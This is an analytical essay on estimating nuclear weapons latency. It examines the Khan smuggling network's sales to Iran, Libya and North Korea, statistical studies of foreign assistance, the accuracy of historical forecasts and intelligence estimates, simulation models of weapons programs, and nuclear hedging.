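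The lack of access isn't evidence that a secret plant exists, but it justifies a wider range on any estimate for Iran, including some chance of very little warning. Nephew notes that nobody can ever satisfactorily disprove the claim that there is a secret plant. In 2003 the United States took Iraq's poor cooperation with inspectors as a sign of hidden weapons programs, which turned out not to exist.

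## Allowing for bought or stolen technology

A state that buys or steals nuclear technology can skip years of work. Fuhrmann and Tkach found that 27 of the 31 countries in their dataset built at least one enrichment or reprocessing plant with foreign assistance, although only 70 of the 241 plants received such help. An estimate of how soon a state could have a bomb therefore has to allow for outside help, but it is hard to judge how much time that help saves. The best evidence comes from a smuggling network that sold similar centrifuge technology to three very different countries.

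### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a contractor to Urenco, the European enrichment company. In 1974 he gained access to classified centrifuge designs, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. He took what he had learned back to Pakistan and built a network of foreign suppliers for the country's enrichment program. Later he used the network to sell to other countries.

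The Carnegie Endowment's *Parsing the Hype* (2010) summarizes a discussion of the network by David Albright and the political scientist Matthew Kroenig. The network had no strict hierarchy, and its members mostly wanted money. Albright thought most of the companies that contributed parts or designs did so unwittingly. The network also worked through countries with weak export controls, according to the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*.

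Iran, Libya and North Korea all bought centrifuge technology, and Libya also got a weapon design. South Africa turned down an offer of centrifuge designs in 1989 because it thought the price was too high.

American intelligence had partly penetrated the network by 2000. In October 2003 the United States and its allies seized centrifuge parts on a ship bound for Libya, and that December Libya publicly gave up its weapons program. Khan reportedly confessed in early 2004. The United States and Britain dismantled Libya's nuclear equipment the same year, according to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview*.

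### Three buyers compared

The sales are a rough natural experiment, because the same sellers supplied much of the same technology to different buyers. Iran received goods that Libya had ordered. The IAEA concluded that Libya had originally ordered most of the items in a 1993 offer to Iran, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's bulletin *核不拡散ニュース No.0076* (Nonproliferation News).

| | Iran | Libya | North Korea |
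| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First purchase from the network | 1987 | 1989–1991 | About 1997 |
| Larger deliveries | 1994–1996 | 1997, then from December 2002 | Dates uncertain |
| What the buyer already had | Good universities, engineers trained abroad, military workshops able to make parts | Little advanced industry and few trained scientists | Its own plutonium program and a missile industry |
| First known results | Assembled and tested centrifuges from 1997 | Got one centrifuge to work by October 2000 | Showed a plant to visitors in 2010 |
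| Later position | Over 18,000 centrifuges by November 2013 | No enriched uranium when it gave up in December 2003 | Plant running, according to North Korea |

The Libyan dates come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), which relies heavily on Libya's own account, though the IAEA checked it against equipment, payment records and interviews with members of the network. Khan first offered to sell Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984. Libya declined because an official thought the project was too demanding for its scientists and industry. It bought technical information a few years later and decided it had overpaid. In 1997 it received 20 ready-assembled centrifuges and parts for another 200, but took about three years to get one to pass a test.

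Libya still went on to order 10,000 centrifuges of a better model, but the parts that arrived did not make up complete machines. It had owned a uranium conversion plant since 1986, but only partly assembled it and never ran it. It also had documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon, but the IAEA concluded that Libya could not design or manufacture the components.

Iran started with less. By its own account to the IAEA, the network delivered only drawings and some parts of two disassembled centrifuges in 1987. The sellers had offered much more, including materials for 2,000 machines, according to another IAEA (2006) report. Iran began the secret assembly and testing that it later admitted ten years after the delivery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gaps Seen in Iran’s Nuclear Disclosure*. Iran also received drawings for a better centrifuge in 1996 but says it did no work on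 them until 2002. Iranian officials told the IAEA that they had lacked the technical and scientific ability to understand the drawings. Iran had reasons to play down its progress, so its account may be incomplete.

Even when Iran had everything it needed to make centrifuges, many of them broke apart. The engineers eventually traced the failures to a small mistake in how technicians handled the parts, according to Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*. Finding it cost them a number of machines and probably weeks of work. In 2007, twenty years after the first purchase, US intelligence judged with moderate confidence that Iran still had "significant technical problems" running its centrifuges. (The Acronym Institute reproduces the estimate.)

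The comparison in the table is less clean than it looks because Libya stopped early. Iran was still building its plant at Natanz six years after its larger deliveries ended in 1996, while Libya was giving up six years after its 1997 delivery. Iran was clearly ahead at that stage, but it did not yet have an enrichment industry either.

Still, Libya had already worked for about a decade with a foreign centrifuge expert, who left in 1992 without getting a machine to run. In its *Case Study*, a presidential commission that reviewed American intelligence on Libya thought slow progress might have been one reason Libya gave up. If so, Libya stopped early partly because its industry was weak.

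Libya got some teaching along with the equipment. *A Case Study of Illicit Transfer of Nuclear and Nuclear-Related Technology* describes a Swiss family that gave the Libyan program extensive centrifuge data and technical training. But Libya had few people who could use the data and training. According to the Washington Institute, a lack of expertise had also kept the country from making full use of its own nuclear research center.

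North Korea is the hardest of the three to learn from. Its plutonium program was older than the purchases, so it did not need Khan's help for its first bomb, but the purchases gave it a second route to bomb material. That route took at most 13 years, the time between the first sale and North Korea showing visitors a plant, since it could have run a hidden plant earlier. *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds* (2018) argues that academic theories underestimated the country and that scholars should reconsider several factors, including foreign technological support.

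### When analysts count purchases as progress

In 1999 US intelligence estimated that Libya could have a nuclear weapon as early as 2015. By 2001 it had learned about foreign assistance to Libya's program and moved the earliest date to 2007, so the minimum time remaining had fallen from 16 years to six. Inspections after December 2003 showed that 2007 had been unrealistic.

The *Case Study* found that analysts knew fairly accurately what Libya owned but misjudged how well Libya could use it. The commission called treating procurement as capability "a fundamental analytical error", which it had also found in estimates of Iraq. Intelligence agencies had collected far more information about purchases than about the people and factories needed to use them. Many technical analysts also knew too little about the scientific and industrial base that a weapons program needs.

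Before 1999 the same agencies had dismissed Libya as "an inept bungler" because it lacked advanced industry and trained scientists. It did lack both, and the new purchases did little to change that. The analysts gave 2007 only as the earliest date by which Libya "could" have a weapon, but their estimates included no likely date or probability, so readers had little other information about the timing.

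### Does outside help usually work?

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, tested whether states that get outside help are more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He counted only "sensitive" assistance, which means help with designing or building a weapon, a significant quantity of weapon-grade material, or help with an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could make such material. Research reactors, power reactors and missiles did not count. He found 12 recipients up to 2000:

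| Outcome | Recipients of sensitive assistance |
| --- | --- |
| Acquired nuclear weapons by 2000 | China, Israel, Pakistan |
| Acquired them later | North Korea |
| Have not acquired them | Algeria, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Japan, Libya, Taiwan |

Other things being equal, a state that had received sensitive help was about eight times as likely to acquire nuclear weapons in a given year as one that had not. Among states that already had a weapons program, those that had received help were a little over four times as likely. Domestic industry had a much larger effect. States that made their own steel and had more than 5,000 megawatts of electrical capacity were about 30 times as likely to acquire nuclear weapons as states that did not meet both conditions. Libya's experience is consistent with these findings.

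Kroenig's figures are too uncertain to adjust an estimate precisely. Suppose, for illustration, that a state with a weapons program has a 3 percent chance of succeeding each year, so that success takes 33 years on average. Multiplying that chance by 4.4, his figure for states with programs, would cut the average to less than eight years. But the standard error he reports implies a 95 percent range for the multiplier of roughly 1.1 to 17, which would put the average anywhere from two to thirty years.

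The result also depends on very few cases. Only three recipients had acquired a weapon by 2000, and Kroenig acknowledges that removing any two of them makes the effect statistically insignificant. His measure is a simple yes or no, so it groups very different kinds of help together. Egypt counts as a recipient because of French help with reprocessing in 1980, but Kroenig also uses Egypt as an example of a country that failed to find a substantial supplier.

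The successful recipients got far more than designs and parts. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant, gave it a weapon design, trained its scientists and let them watch French nuclear tests. Israel assembled its first weapon in 1967. When China supplied enrichment technology to Pakistan in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully working.

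Alexander Montgomery, another political scientist, was more skeptical about what help could achieve. In *Ringing In Proliferation* (2005) he reviewed the technical progress of Iran, Libya and North Korea and concluded that none had cut its development time significantly. He blamed their lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain mostly by doing a job or working beside someone who can do it, rather than from drawings. The CIA's *Tacit Knowledge as Factor* also treats the time a new program needs to acquire this knowledge as a source of delay.

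Montgomery later argued that nuclear assistance can slow a program down. This could happen, for example, if a buyer pursues better equipment before it has mastered what it has. Libya ordered thousands of advanced centrifuges when it had barely got one of the older ones to work. It is impossible to know whether Libya would have done better with less help, though its earlier record suggests it would not have.

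Kroenig and Montgomery disagree less than they seem to, because Kroenig's successful cases are mostly countries where a friendly government built plants or sent experts, while Montgomery was writing about the customers of a smuggling network. Some of his pessimism about those customers is out of date, since North Korea tested a weapon in 2006 and Iran later built thousands of centrifuges. But Iran took more than twenty years to reach that point, so Montgomery was largely right about how long it would take.

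### Did Pakistan's government approve the sales?

Researchers disagree about whether Khan's sales were state assistance or a private crime. The distinction matters for the datasets because Fuhrmann and Tkach count foreign assistance only if a government approved it. They include the sales to Iran because they assume Pakistan approved them. Kroenig lists Pakistan as a supplier to all three buyers and calls the help state-sponsored "according to any reasonable definition of the term", because senior officials supported it.

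Pakistan's government denies authorizing the sales. Khan has variously claimed that he had permission and that his network acted without his active involvement. According to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Chronology*, a letter he allegedly wrote to his wife in 2003 describes the help to Iran and North Korea as approved and encouraged by the government but is less clear about Libya. Khan reportedly meant the letter as insurance in case the government turned on him, so he had a motive to spread the blame.

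Albright took a middle position at the Carnegie Endowment event. He thought the centrifuge transfers to North Korea had some high-level support, while those to Libya and most of those to Iran did not. This seems the most reasonable reading, because high-level support could have varied in a business that ran for more than fifteen years.

Adopting Albright's view would remove Libya from Kroenig's list, but Iran would probably stay because China also helped it. Removing Libya would probably make Kroenig's main result slightly stronger, since Libya is one of the clearest examples of a country that received help and never got a bomb.

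A supplier government's approval affects an estimate of how fast a country could build a weapon mainly through the help that comes with it. A government can send its engineers abroad for years and hand over weapon-grade material. Khan's network sold machines and some training, and its shipments could be seized or its members arrested at any time.

### Adjusting an estimate for outside help

**Purchases shorten the work of designing and obtaining equipment much more than the work of learning to run it.** The stages look roughly like this:

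| Stage | Time that purchases can save | What the state still has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designing centrifuges | Years | Understand the designs |
| Obtaining parts | Years, while deliveries last | Make its own if the supplier is caught |
| Running a plant reliably | Little, unless foreign experts come too | Train people and fix failures |
| Producing enough material | None, unless the state buys the material itself | Run the plant for long enough |
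| Weaponization | Some of the design work | Make and assemble the components |

Suppose, using invented figures, that a state would need three years to design a centrifuge, three to make enough of them, four to learn to run a plant and one to enrich the uranium, for a total of 11 years. If buying designs and parts cut the six years of design and manufacturing to two, the state would still need seven years. An analyst who assumed the state could run the machines as soon as they were delivered would leave out the four years of learning and estimate three years.

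The learning period should be longer for a country like Libya than for one like Iran. Carrigan found that successful programs almost always relied on their own scientists, many of whom had trained abroad early on, and almost never recruited foreigners for important work. Where a country's engineers have trained may therefore be a better guide to its speed than what it has bought.

Outside help can also change a state's latency before anything visible changes at home. In April 1978 the CIA thought that even a crude Pakistani bomb was probably many years away, partly because Pakistan would have trouble getting a reprocessing plant. By December it had learned from European intelligence that Pakistan was building an enrichment plant, a route its April assessment had not considered. By March 1979 the State Department expected the plant to start producing enough material for a weapons program by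 1983. Pakistan's industry had hardly changed in those eleven months, and the country had already had the stolen designs for years.

Neither of the usual ways of listing latent states would have revealed this in time, because an industrial index leaves out stolen designs and a count of operating plants leaves out a plant until it runs. Libya's orders were just as hard to detect from inside the country, because the equipment came from companies in 13 others. The IAEA also warned that much of the network's sensitive information, including material on weapon design, was in electronic form and easy to copy, so nobody can be sure who else has it. An estimate for a state with capable engineers but no known plant should therefore include some chance that the state is several years further along than it looks.

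A follower would gain the most time by buying or stealing fissile material. According to Kroenig, China gave Pakistan enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. A delivery like that cuts breakout time to zero, however little the recipient has built, and leaves only the weapon itself to build.

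## Checking latency estimates against the historical record

People who use latency estimates usually believe that states able to build a nuclear weapon are more likely to build one, and that states that look closer to a weapon would finish sooner. These beliefs need separate checks, because a state could be very close to a weapon and not want one. There is some historical evidence for both, but there are few clean tests of speed because most states that could have tried to build a weapon never did.

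### Are latent states more likely to arm?

Fuhrmann and Tkach counted 31 countries as latent at some time. Ten of them, just under a third, built nuclear weapons, and none of the other 160 or so countries did. Whitlark and Mehta count 32 latent countries, which barely changes the share.

A state can't make its own bomb without making fissile material, so every country that armed had to become latent first. The gap between a third and zero would therefore exist even if owning a plant had no effect on whether governments want a bomb.

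A more useful question is whether capacity makes a government more likely to start a weapons program. According to Sagan, Jo and Gartzke found a strong positive correlation between capacity and starting a program. However, their index mostly measures industry, so the result may partly mean that industrial countries start more weapons programs.

The causation could also run the other way, because governments that want a bomb build enrichment and reprocessing plants to get one. The five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognizes all sought weapons before they had full civilian programs, so their plants followed from the decision to arm. Of the other 26 latent countries, 5 built weapons, or about 19 percent. Some of those five also decided to arm before they had the plants. Pakistan, for example, started its weapons program in 1972 and did not produce highly enriched uranium until 1983.

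India is a somewhat better fit for the idea that capacity encourages arming, because its existing nuclear establishment helped create the demand for a weapon. Sagan cites work by Itty Abraham showing that Indian nuclear laboratories' weak record in producing electricity encouraged them to lobby the government for a bomb.

Koch (2014), in *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs*, tried to separate these influences with event history analysis. This method estimates the chance that an event happens in a given year, among the states where it has not happened yet. Koch included every country from 1939 onward. Having a nuclear strategic rival and having reactor experience most increased a state's chance of starting a weapons program.

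The reactor experience came before the decision, so this finding is less open to reverse causation than a simple correlation. Reverse causation is still possible, because a government might buy a reactor partly to keep a weapons option open.

Nicholas Miller concluded in a 2017 study that the link between civilian nuclear energy programs and proliferation is overstated. These programs add to a state's technical capacity, but they also draw foreign attention, which makes a parallel weapons program easier to discover, and they give the state more to lose if suppliers cut it off. Miller and Koch may both be right, because a research reactor trains people without making the country depend on anyone, whereas a fleet of power stations usually needs foreign fuel and parts.

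The share of economically capable states that engage in nuclear weapons activity has also fallen. Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt counted 58 capable states before the NPT opened for signature in 1968, of which 24 (41 percent) engaged in some nuclear weapons activity. Afterwards, 13 of 83 did (16 percent). An analyst who applied the older rate to today's latent states would probably expect far too many new weapons programs.

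### A "danger zone" in the middle

The Nuclear Fuel Cycle Index is meant to find the level of capacity at which the risk is highest. It scores a country from 0 to 10 on eight parts of its civilian nuclear program. Enrichment and reprocessing count for up to 2 points each. Uranium mining, conversion, fuel fabrication, heavy water production, research reactors and power reactors count for up to 1 each. Plants score more if they are larger or have run longer, up to ten years.

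| Country and year | Score | Position at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Syria, 2007 | 0.8 | Israel bombed its unfinished reactor |
| Libya, 2003 | 2.4 | Gave up its weapons program |
| Iraq, 1991 | 3.4 | Lost the Gulf War, which ended its program |
| South Africa, 1982 | 4.4 | Had two nuclear devices |
| North Korea, 2006 | 5.5 | First nuclear test |
| Israel, 1979 | 5.7 | Suspected nuclear test |
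| India, 1974 | 6.5 | First nuclear test |
| Pakistan, 1990 | 6.5 | United States stopped certifying that it had no bomb |
| Brazil, 1998 | 6.6 | Joined the NPT |
| Argentina, 1995 | 7.2 | Joined the NPT |

On this evidence, the "danger zone" runs from 4.4 to 6.5. States below that range can't build a bomb even if they want one, while states above it have passed up many chances to build one, which suggests they don't want to.

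That argument is sensible, but the data support it less than the pattern implies. The zone runs from the lowest to the highest score among the five countries that succeeded, so it was certain to contain all of them. The full comparison covers only 14 countries. Brazil falls outside the zone by a tenth of a point, which a country can gain by running the same uranium mine for another five years.

Reverse causation may explain part of the pattern too. A country that mainly wants a bomb has little reason to build a complete civilian fuel industry, so it is likely to end up with a middling score. The score would then partly reflect what the government already wants. It could still help an intelligence agency decide which countries to watch, but it would not mean that reaching a score of 5 makes a government want a bomb.

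South Korea was inside the zone in 2019, which implies that larger enrichment and reprocessing plants would make it a lower risk by raising its score above the zone, even though they would also let it build a bomb sooner. Encouraging South Korea to build them makes sense only if its score would be as good a guide to its intentions as it would be without foreign encouragement, and there is no evidence for that.

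### Scoring a forecast from 1977

In 1977 Wohlstetter's team made the best-known forecast of how quickly different countries could build and test a nuclear weapon. The team put Japan, West Germany, South Africa, Belgium, Taiwan, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada and Sweden in a one-year group, for states with access to fissile material. It put 15 others in a four-year group, for states with only a reactor and its spent fuel, and the rest in a group that would need six years or more.

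| Country | Forecast | What happened | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Africa | 1 year | Reportedly assembled its first working device in 1979 | Forecast too short by about half |
| The other eight in its group | 1 year | No bomb | Mostly not tested |
| Pakistan | 4 years | Made highly enriched uranium in 1983, and tested a device without bomb material in it | Forecast too short by about two years |
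| Iran | 4 years | Bought its first centrifuge technology in 1987; suspended its weapons program in 2003 | Forecast much too short |
| Israel | 4 years | Had assembled its first weapon in 1967 | In the wrong group |
| The other twelve in their group | 4 years | No bomb | Mostly not tested |
| Iraq | 6 years or more | About nine years of secret enrichment work by 1991, without enough material for a bomb | Consistent |
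| Libya | 6 years or more | No enriched uranium by 2003 | Consistent |
| North Korea | 6 years or more | First test in 2006 | Consistent, but probably in the wrong group |

South Africa and Pakistan were already working toward a weapon in 1977, so the time each took is measured from that year. South Africa missed its forecast mainly because it had no highly enriched uranium. It built a test site in 1977 and may have assembled a device that year, but without the uranium. Pakistan came closer to its forecast, but it enriched uranium, while Wohlstetter's team had expected countries in Pakistan's group to build a reprocessing plant.

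North Korea had run a research reactor since 1965, which should have put it in the four-year group. Its time to a bomb is hard to measure because nobody outside the country knows when it decided to build one, and an agreement with the United States interrupted its plutonium work from 1994. The forecast of "six years or more" is also easy to satisfy, since only a country that finished sooner could have proved it wrong.

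Aside from Israel's, the estimates in the table that can be checked against events were too short. They were more accurate about the order in which countries would finish than about how long each would take. South Africa finished before Pakistan, and both finished well before North Korea, while Iraq and Libya never finished. This is some evidence that states with more nuclear latency can arm faster, but it comes from a handful of countries. Motivation could also explain some of the pattern, since a government in a hurry is likely to have built its plants early and to work hard afterwards.

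### Why most of the forecast went untested

Wohlstetter forecast that Japan could have a bomb within a year if it decided to build one. Japan never decided to, so its lack of a bomb in 1978 neither contradicts nor supports the forecast. The same is true of most of the 24 countries that the team named. A one-year estimate would be refuted only if a country made a determined attempt, without much interference, and took far longer.

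India first tested a nuclear device ten years after China did, but that gap overstates how long India needed to build one, because it spent much of the time deciding whether to. When China tested its first bomb in 1964, India was arguably 6 to 18 months from being able to do the same. Its government decided to test in 1972, and the test followed in 1974. The political scientist Gaurav Kampani found that India then took about 15 years to turn its device into a weapon it could deliver.

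Attacks create a similar gap in the record. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) reports that Iran's closeness to a bomb did not deter major Israeli and American attacks, and that Iran became less secure as its nuclear program advanced from 2023 to 2025. If Iran still has no bomb in ten years, that will be little evidence of how quickly it could have built one in early 2025.

Event history methods can handle some of this by counting a country as not having armed up to a certain date, without assuming that it tried and failed. But they can't show how fast Japan would have built a bomb, because there are no data on Japanese governments that decided to build one.

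### How long the plants have taken

Researchers have more cases to work with if they time enrichment and reprocessing plants instead of whole weapons. Zentner, Coles and Talbert (2005), in *Nuclear Proliferation Technology Trends Analysis*, did this for the US Department of Energy at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. They included failed and abandoned efforts in their history, which many studies leave out. Sagan reproduces their results:

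| Technology | Countries interested | Countries that succeeded | Average time to a pilot plant | Average time to production |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centrifuge enrichment | 18 | 7 | 8 years | 14 years |
| Gaseous diffusion enrichment | 6 | 5 | Not given | 6 years |
| Electromagnetic enrichment | 11 | 1 | 2 years | 3 years |
| Laser enrichment | 14 | None | Not given | Not given |
| Reprocessing | 19 | 13 | 6 years | 10 years |

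Here success means making more than gram quantities, and production means making significant quantities of material.

These figures suggest that Wohlstetter's team was too optimistic about reprocessing. They allowed four years to build a plant, but countries took six on average to get a pilot plant and ten to reach production. These averages also leave out the countries that failed. Six of the 19 countries interested in reprocessing never succeeded, nor did 11 of the 18 interested in centrifuges. The estimate of about 14 years for a country starting on centrifuges therefore applies only if it succeeds.

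Countries also varied widely around these averages. Pakistan produced highly enriched uranium about nine years after Khan saw the centrifuge designs, while Iran still had serious technical problems 20 years after its first purchase from his network.

Some averages rest on hardly any evidence. The three-year figure for electromagnetic enrichment comes from the only country that succeeded with it, and Iraq's difficulties with enrichment in the 1980s are a reason not to expect others to match it. The results also include an average of 11 years to production for chemical enrichment, even though no country had succeeded with that method.

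Zentner and colleagues thought their timeframes were representative of current efforts. Sagan disagrees because the times depend on the countries involved and on conditions that change. Export controls have tightened, which slows newcomers, but smuggling networks and the spread of related technology can speed them up. He also warns against treating the shortest time on record as the worst case, since the record mixes advanced industrial states with much poorer ones.

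The averages are most useful for checking forecasts about a country that is starting from nothing. An analyst who expects such a country to have a working centrifuge industry in three years should explain why it would be so much faster than the others. The averages are of little use for a country that already runs centrifuges.

### Why programs change speed

Latency estimates usually assume that a state works as fast as it can, but Koch's study shows how often states don't. The study distinguishes the stage a program has reached, such as having fissile material, from the program's pace, which changes when a government decides to speed up or slow down.

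Pakistan both sped up and slowed down its program. Its government decided to accelerate in 1975 and again in 1977, and it had highly enriched uranium six years after the second decision. By 1986 it could deliver a weapon by aircraft. In 1989 civilian and military leaders agreed that they had enough to deter an attack, and they slowed the program, possibly also to reassure the United States. Pakistan held its first full nuclear tests in 1998 and decided to speed up again in about 2007. The 26 years between the start of the program and the first tests are therefore a poor measure of how fast Pakistan could build a weapon.

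Koch identified decisions to accelerate in every known nuclear weapons program and looked for what made them more likely. Foreign threats mattered much less for these decisions than for decisions to start a program. States were less likely to accelerate when the military had more power in government and more likely when their nuclear agencies were more independent.

If Koch is right, two countries with the same plants and the same enemies could move at quite different speeds because of how their governments work. Bad management can also slow a program, and Sagan cites Jacques Hymans's theory that highly personal dictatorships take longer and fail more often. Sanctions and export controls can slow a program by making equipment harder to get.

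All of this is hard to use in a live estimate because leaders usually decide to accelerate in secret, and the results appear months or years later. American newspapers did not report the effects of Pakistan's 2007 decision until 2009. An analyst can find out who runs a country's nuclear agency, but that only helps estimate how likely the government is to speed up, not how many months it would save.

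### Simulating a weapons program

*Nuclear Weapons Latency* (Sweeney, 2014) describes a computer model that researchers at Texas A&M University built to estimate how long a state would take to get a nuclear weapon it could deliver by conventional means. This is a later endpoint than those used for breakout time or a crude device. The model makes uncertainty more explicit than a single forecast does.

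The model is a network of tasks called a Petri net. NSSPI (2021), the university's nuclear security center, describes its parts as places, transitions and arcs. A place is a condition, such as having enough enriched uranium. A transition is an activity that changes one condition into another, and the arcs show which conditions each activity needs. Running the model involves these steps:

1. The analyst maps the routes to a weapon, including uranium, plutonium and delivery systems.
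2. The analyst marks what the state already has, so that the model doesn't make it repeat finished work.
3. Each remaining activity gets a range of possible durations.
4. The computer picks a duration for each activity at random and works through the network. An activity can't start until everything it needs is ready.
5. The computer records when the state gets its first deliverable weapon, and then repeats the exercise many times.

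The result is a spread of times instead of one date. Harney's schedule for a first weapon also used a network of tasks, but the random durations make an important difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that producing the material takes either 6 or 18 months and the other weapon work takes either 9 or 15, all equally likely. The two run in parallel, followed by three months of final assembly.

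| Material | Other weapon work | Total with assembly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 15 months | 18 months |
| 18 months | 9 months | 21 months |
| 18 months | 15 months | 21 months |

The average total is 18 months. An analyst who used only the average duration of each task, 12 months for both, would get 15 months. This estimate is too low because the project has to wait for whichever task finishes last. The error can grow when there are many parallel tasks, because at least one is likely to run late. This may be one reason why engineering estimates such as Wohlstetter's tend to be too short.

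Sweeney assumes that the state has decided to build a weapon, that the analyst knows the network of routes, and that the analyst can estimate how long each activity takes. He calls these assumptions simple, but most of the difficulty lies in the last two. In 1978 the CIA did not know that Pakistan was pursuing enrichment, so a model built from its assessment would have left out the route Pakistan took. Sweeney also tried using the model to select the most attractive route for the state, which might improve the estimate in some cases but required many more assumptions.

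### What the model fitted and what it predicted

The original plan was to check the model against all known weapons programs, successful and unsuccessful, according to NSSPI's *Nuclear Weapons Latency*. The team and its students have applied it to these cases:

| Case | Did the modelers know the outcome? | What they found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan Project | Yes | The model worked as intended; some inputs made the expected time longer, and others widened its range |
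| Pakistan and South Africa | Yes | More confidence in the model; Khan may have had little effect on Pakistan's speed |
| India's 1974 test | Yes | "Reasonably accurate" times for the material and the weapon |
| South Korea with new plants | No, because the plants were hypothetical | Enrichment or either of two reprocessing methods would shorten the time |
| Iran with and without the 2015 deal | No | The deal caused a "sizable increase" in the time |

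According to Charlton's *A Nuclear Weapons Latency Computational Tool*, the Manhattan Project case served mainly to test whether the software worked and which inputs mattered most. *Nuclear Weapons Latency Calculation to Verify the Historical India Case* (Nurym, 2021) tested accuracy by calculating the time needed to obtain enough plutonium and the time needed to obtain a weapon, and concluded that the method was sound.

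That is encouraging, but it is a weaker test than predicting an unknown date. India's history was public, so anyone choosing durations for its program could know roughly what they should add up to. A stricter test would use durations only from other countries and check whether the model gave the right date for India. All four historical checks also used countries that built a bomb. A model that does well on them could still do badly on a country like Libya, where the program stalled.

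Sweeney accepts that true experimental validation is impossible for a model of future events, and he is right, because nobody can run a country's weapons program a hundred times. But the team could publish forecasts for parts of a program that outsiders can later observe, such as the opening of a plant, and score those forecasts.

The Iran study comes closer to a real forecast. Johansen (2016), in *The Nuclear Weapons Latency Value of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, used the reported capacity of Iranian plants where it was known and otherwise used durations from Pakistan's program. Pakistan is a natural choice because Iran's centrifuges came from the same network. However, Pakistan went from centrifuge designs to highly enriched uranium much faster than Iran learned to run its machines well, so using Pakistan's durations could make Iran look faster than it was.

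The comparison between Iran with and without the deal should be more reliable than either estimate alone, because both use many of the same borrowed durations. Johansen attributes the longer estimate under the deal to the large cuts in Iran's nuclear material and enrichment capacity. No later event can confirm the result directly, because Iran did not build a bomb under either set of conditions.

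Sweeney's finding about Khan is harder to accept at face value. He found that Khan changed Pakistan's route to a bomb but may have had little effect on how long it took. This could be true if Pakistan would otherwise have obtained plutonium at about the same time. But the finding depends on the modelers' estimate of how long the plutonium route would have taken, and foreign opposition to Pakistan's planned reprocessing plant might have delayed that route for years.

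### The record of intelligence estimates

Intelligence agencies have information that academics lack, and their forecasts carry more weight with governments. Alexander Montgomery, who doubted that smuggled technology saved much time, and Adam Mount studied how well American agencies had done. *Misunderestimation* (2006), which appears to be an early version of their study, describes an uneven record, with some programs overestimated and others underestimated. Four cases show errors in both directions, and one forecast that was about right:

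| Program | Estimate | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet Union, 1940s | Most probable date for a bomb: 1953 | First test in 1949 |
| Pakistan, March 1979 | Enough material for a weapons program by 1983 | Produced highly enriched uranium in 1983 |
| Iraq, before 1991 | Further from a bomb than it was | Inspectors found a much more advanced program after the Gulf War |
| Libya, 2001 | A bomb possible by 2007 | Had no enriched uranium at the end of 2003 |

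Individual guesses about the Soviet Union were even less accurate. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviets to need 20 years, and President Truman thought they would never match the American achievement. Groves knew as much as anyone about the work involved, but that did not help him judge how fast another country could do it, particularly one with spies in the American program.

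The Pakistani estimate shows what agencies can do when they know which plant to watch. Analysts had found out about Pakistan's enrichment plant by March 1979, so they could base their timeline on a specific facility.

Estimates of delivery systems can be wrong in the same way. According to a New York Times report cited by the political science site Good Authority, officials told President Trump he would have at least four years to stop North Korea from developing a missile that could hit an American city. North Korea tested its first intercontinental missiles in 2017, during his first year in office. Good Authority also notes past episodes of exaggerated alarm.

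Agencies have erred in both directions, so governments can't correct every estimate the same way. An analyst who doubles every estimate to correct for Libya would make the Soviet error worse. The causes of these errors may offer some guidance. Agencies overestimated Libya when they counted its purchases, and underestimated Iraq when they did not know about its secret plants. It makes sense to lengthen an estimate that relies on untested equipment, and to allow for an earlier date when a capable state might have undiscovered plants.

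### Is a general measure possible?

Sagan concludes that any general measure of latency "is likely to be a chimera". He points out that weapons programs have no standard length, because countries differ in urgency, political unity and the arsenal they want. Pakistan's changes of pace and the wide range of times for centrifuge programs support his conclusion.

The best reply is that an estimate doesn't have to be general to be useful. The Texas A&M method is the same for every country, but its network, starting point and durations can vary, and it produces a range of estimates. An analyst can run it once for a crash program and again for a slower one. Charlton stresses that it helps compare policy options, such as whether to sell a country a particular technology, which doesn't require an exact date.

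Sagan's objection still applies whenever the analyst has to use durations from another country, as Johansen did for parts of Iran's program. It applies more strongly to Wohlstetter's groups and the laboratory averages, which give the same number of years to every country with the same plants. These estimates can help show which of two countries is closer to a bomb, but the historical record gives little reason to think they are accurate to within a year.

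## Judging whether a capable state will stop short of a bomb

To judge how likely a state is to have a bomb by a given date, an analyst needs to estimate the chance that its government will decide to build one, as well as how fast it could do so.

Ranking states only by how fast they could build a bomb can give the wrong order for how likely they are to have one. In an invented example, one state could build a weapon in a year but has only a 2 percent chance each year of deciding to. A second state would need four years, but there is a 40 percent chance that its leaders have already decided to build one. If nobody interferes, the faster state has about an 8 percent chance of having a bomb within five years, and the slower one has at least a 40 percent chance.

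### Hedging

In the 1960s many people expected that dozens of countries would soon have nuclear weapons. In *Never Say Never Again*, Levite tried to explain why they didn't. He gave most of the credit to the United States for creating a political climate that encouraged restraint, but he also argued that many states were hedging, which means deliberately keeping the option of building a bomb without building one.

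A state can hedge while expanding its nuclear program or while scaling it back. Eric Brewer, a former intelligence official, notes in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* that Iran arguably hedged while scaling back under the 2015 deal, when it accepted limits but kept its enrichment program. He thinks governments hedge largely to get some of the security of a bomb without the risks of a full weapons program. Often their leaders also can't agree on whether to build a bomb.

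A hedging program can look much like a civil one or a slow weapons program. These are the main signs to look for:

| Sign | Civil ambition | Hedging | Slow weapons program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political decision | No interest in a weapon | Keep the option | Build a weapon |
| Enrichment or reprocessing | Fits the needs of reactors or research | Shortens the time to a bomb, whatever the reactors need | Makes material for bombs |
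| Openness | Plants usually open from the start | Usually open, because rivals have to know about the option | Often secret |
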